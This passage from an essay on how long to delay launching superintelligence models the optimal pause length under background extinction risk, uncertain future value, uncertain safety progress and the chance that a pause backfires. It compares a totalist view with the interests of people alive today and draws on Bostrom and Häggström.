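Extinction during the wait would also kill people alive today, which the last two rows of the table leave out. If we include this, a background risk of 1% a year cuts their best wait from nine years to about three and a half. Bostrom adds that a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could devastate living people even if humanity later recovered. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that killed a tenth of the population would shorten their best wait by about nine months, but barely change the totalist's.

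### Averaging over uncertain inputs

Nobody knows K, and the largest possible values dominate its average. Suppose a person has a 1% credence in totalism. If they are sure that K is 10, they should wait about 10 years. If they instead think there is a 1% chance that K is 70,000, the average rises to about 710 and the best wait rises to 22 years. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% adds only another seven years, because the wait is then close to its maximum. The best wait therefore depends much more on whether someone gives a very long future any serious probability than on how high that probability is.

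Uncertainty about background risk has the opposite effect. A totalist who thinks background risks of 0.01% and 1% are equally likely should wait about 15 years, which is much closer to the best delay for a 1% risk (eight years) than for a 0.01% risk (51 years). This is because a long wait under the high risk loses far more than launching a few decades early under the low one.

Uncertainty about the pace of safety progress shrinks during the wait. Suppose research will remove either 1% or 50% of the remaining risk each year, with equal probability. A totalist who has to fix the delay in advance should choose about 12 years. But a couple of years of research would probably reveal which case is true, and the totalist could then launch after seven years if progress is fast or wait 79 if it is slow. For people alive today, the best fixed delay is just under four years, because if progress is fast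 they get most of the benefit by then, and if it is slow they have lost only a few years.

All these calculations assume that a delay lowers the launch risk. If there is a real chance that it raises the risk, both views can favor launching now. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a year's delay lowers a 20% risk by two percentage points, and a 20% chance that it raises the risk by x points. The average reduction is then 1.6 − 0.2x points. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only if this reduction is at least about 0.61 points, so they should launch at once if x is more than about 5. For a totalist, the threshold is about 0.08 points, so if x is more than about 7.6, both views favor launching at once and the credence in totalism makes no difference.

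Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire like this. An exemption for national security could move AI from civilian companies to the military, with less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety work. An international ban could lead countries to cheat in secret or accuse others of cheating. A pause that came too early might seem pointless in hindsight and make people less willing to pause when it would help.

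A pause could also become permanent. On the figures above, a nine-year pause raises the life expectancy of people alive today from 1,120 to 1,210 years, but a permanent ban would reduce it to about 40. The pause is therefore bad for them if it has more than about an 8% chance of becoming permanent. For a totalist who considers a permanent ban as bad as extinction, a 29-year pause is bad if that chance is more than about 17%.

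Those limits are low enough that a pause ending automatically on a fixed date, or when a system passes agreed safety tests, could be worthwhile when an open-ended pause of the same expected length is not.

### When people alive today still change the answer

Concern for people alive today can change *whether* to delay only when safety progress is slow. At a launch risk of 20%, the two views differ on whether to wait if a year of delay removes between roughly 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points of risk. Even then, this concern changes the decision only if w is small. If research removes 1% of the risk a year, waiting is justified when w is above about 2.4, which corresponds to a credence in totalism of about 0.24% if K is 1,000 and 0.003% if K is 70,000.

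The interests of people alive today affect the best *length* of the delay under a wider range of assumptions, but only if w is below about 10. w could be that low because a person is almost certain that totalism is false, expects humanity's future to be short, refuses to let large stakes dominate their decisions, or expects AI successors to retain nearly all the value of the future.

People alive today would also want delays of different lengths for themselves. Suppose a 30-year-old has a 0.15% chance of dying this year, a 70-year-old has a 2.5% chance, and both chances double every eight years. With a 20% launch risk and 10% progress, the 30-year-old should want to wait about 15 years and the 70-year-old about five months. Häggström argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Because most people are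 young, a majority might insist on a longer wait than the nine years that maximise average life expectancy. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, the wait for consent could last decades.

Better medicine and a safer world could remove much of the conflict between the two views. Bostrom thinks that if people became safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly and cautiously.

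The timing of a delay can also change. In Bostrom's phase model, people alive today do best to build the system quickly and then pause for 1.3 years. At realistic death rates, building quickly has only a slight advantage, which a w of about 1 is enough to cancel. A totalist would wait much longer. If the system were ready today and progress slowed first to 5% and then to 2% a year, later generations would do best with a pause of about 33 years, after which the launch risk would be 4.7%.

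Suppose instead that the system takes five years to build and that research removes 5% of the risk each year during that time. The same low risk can then be reached after about 25 years in total, because five fairly productive early years replace almost 13 slow ones at the end. Someone who gives nearly all the weight to people alive today might therefore oppose slowing AI development now but support a short pause once the system exists. A totalist with the same expectations would support both the slowdown and the pause.
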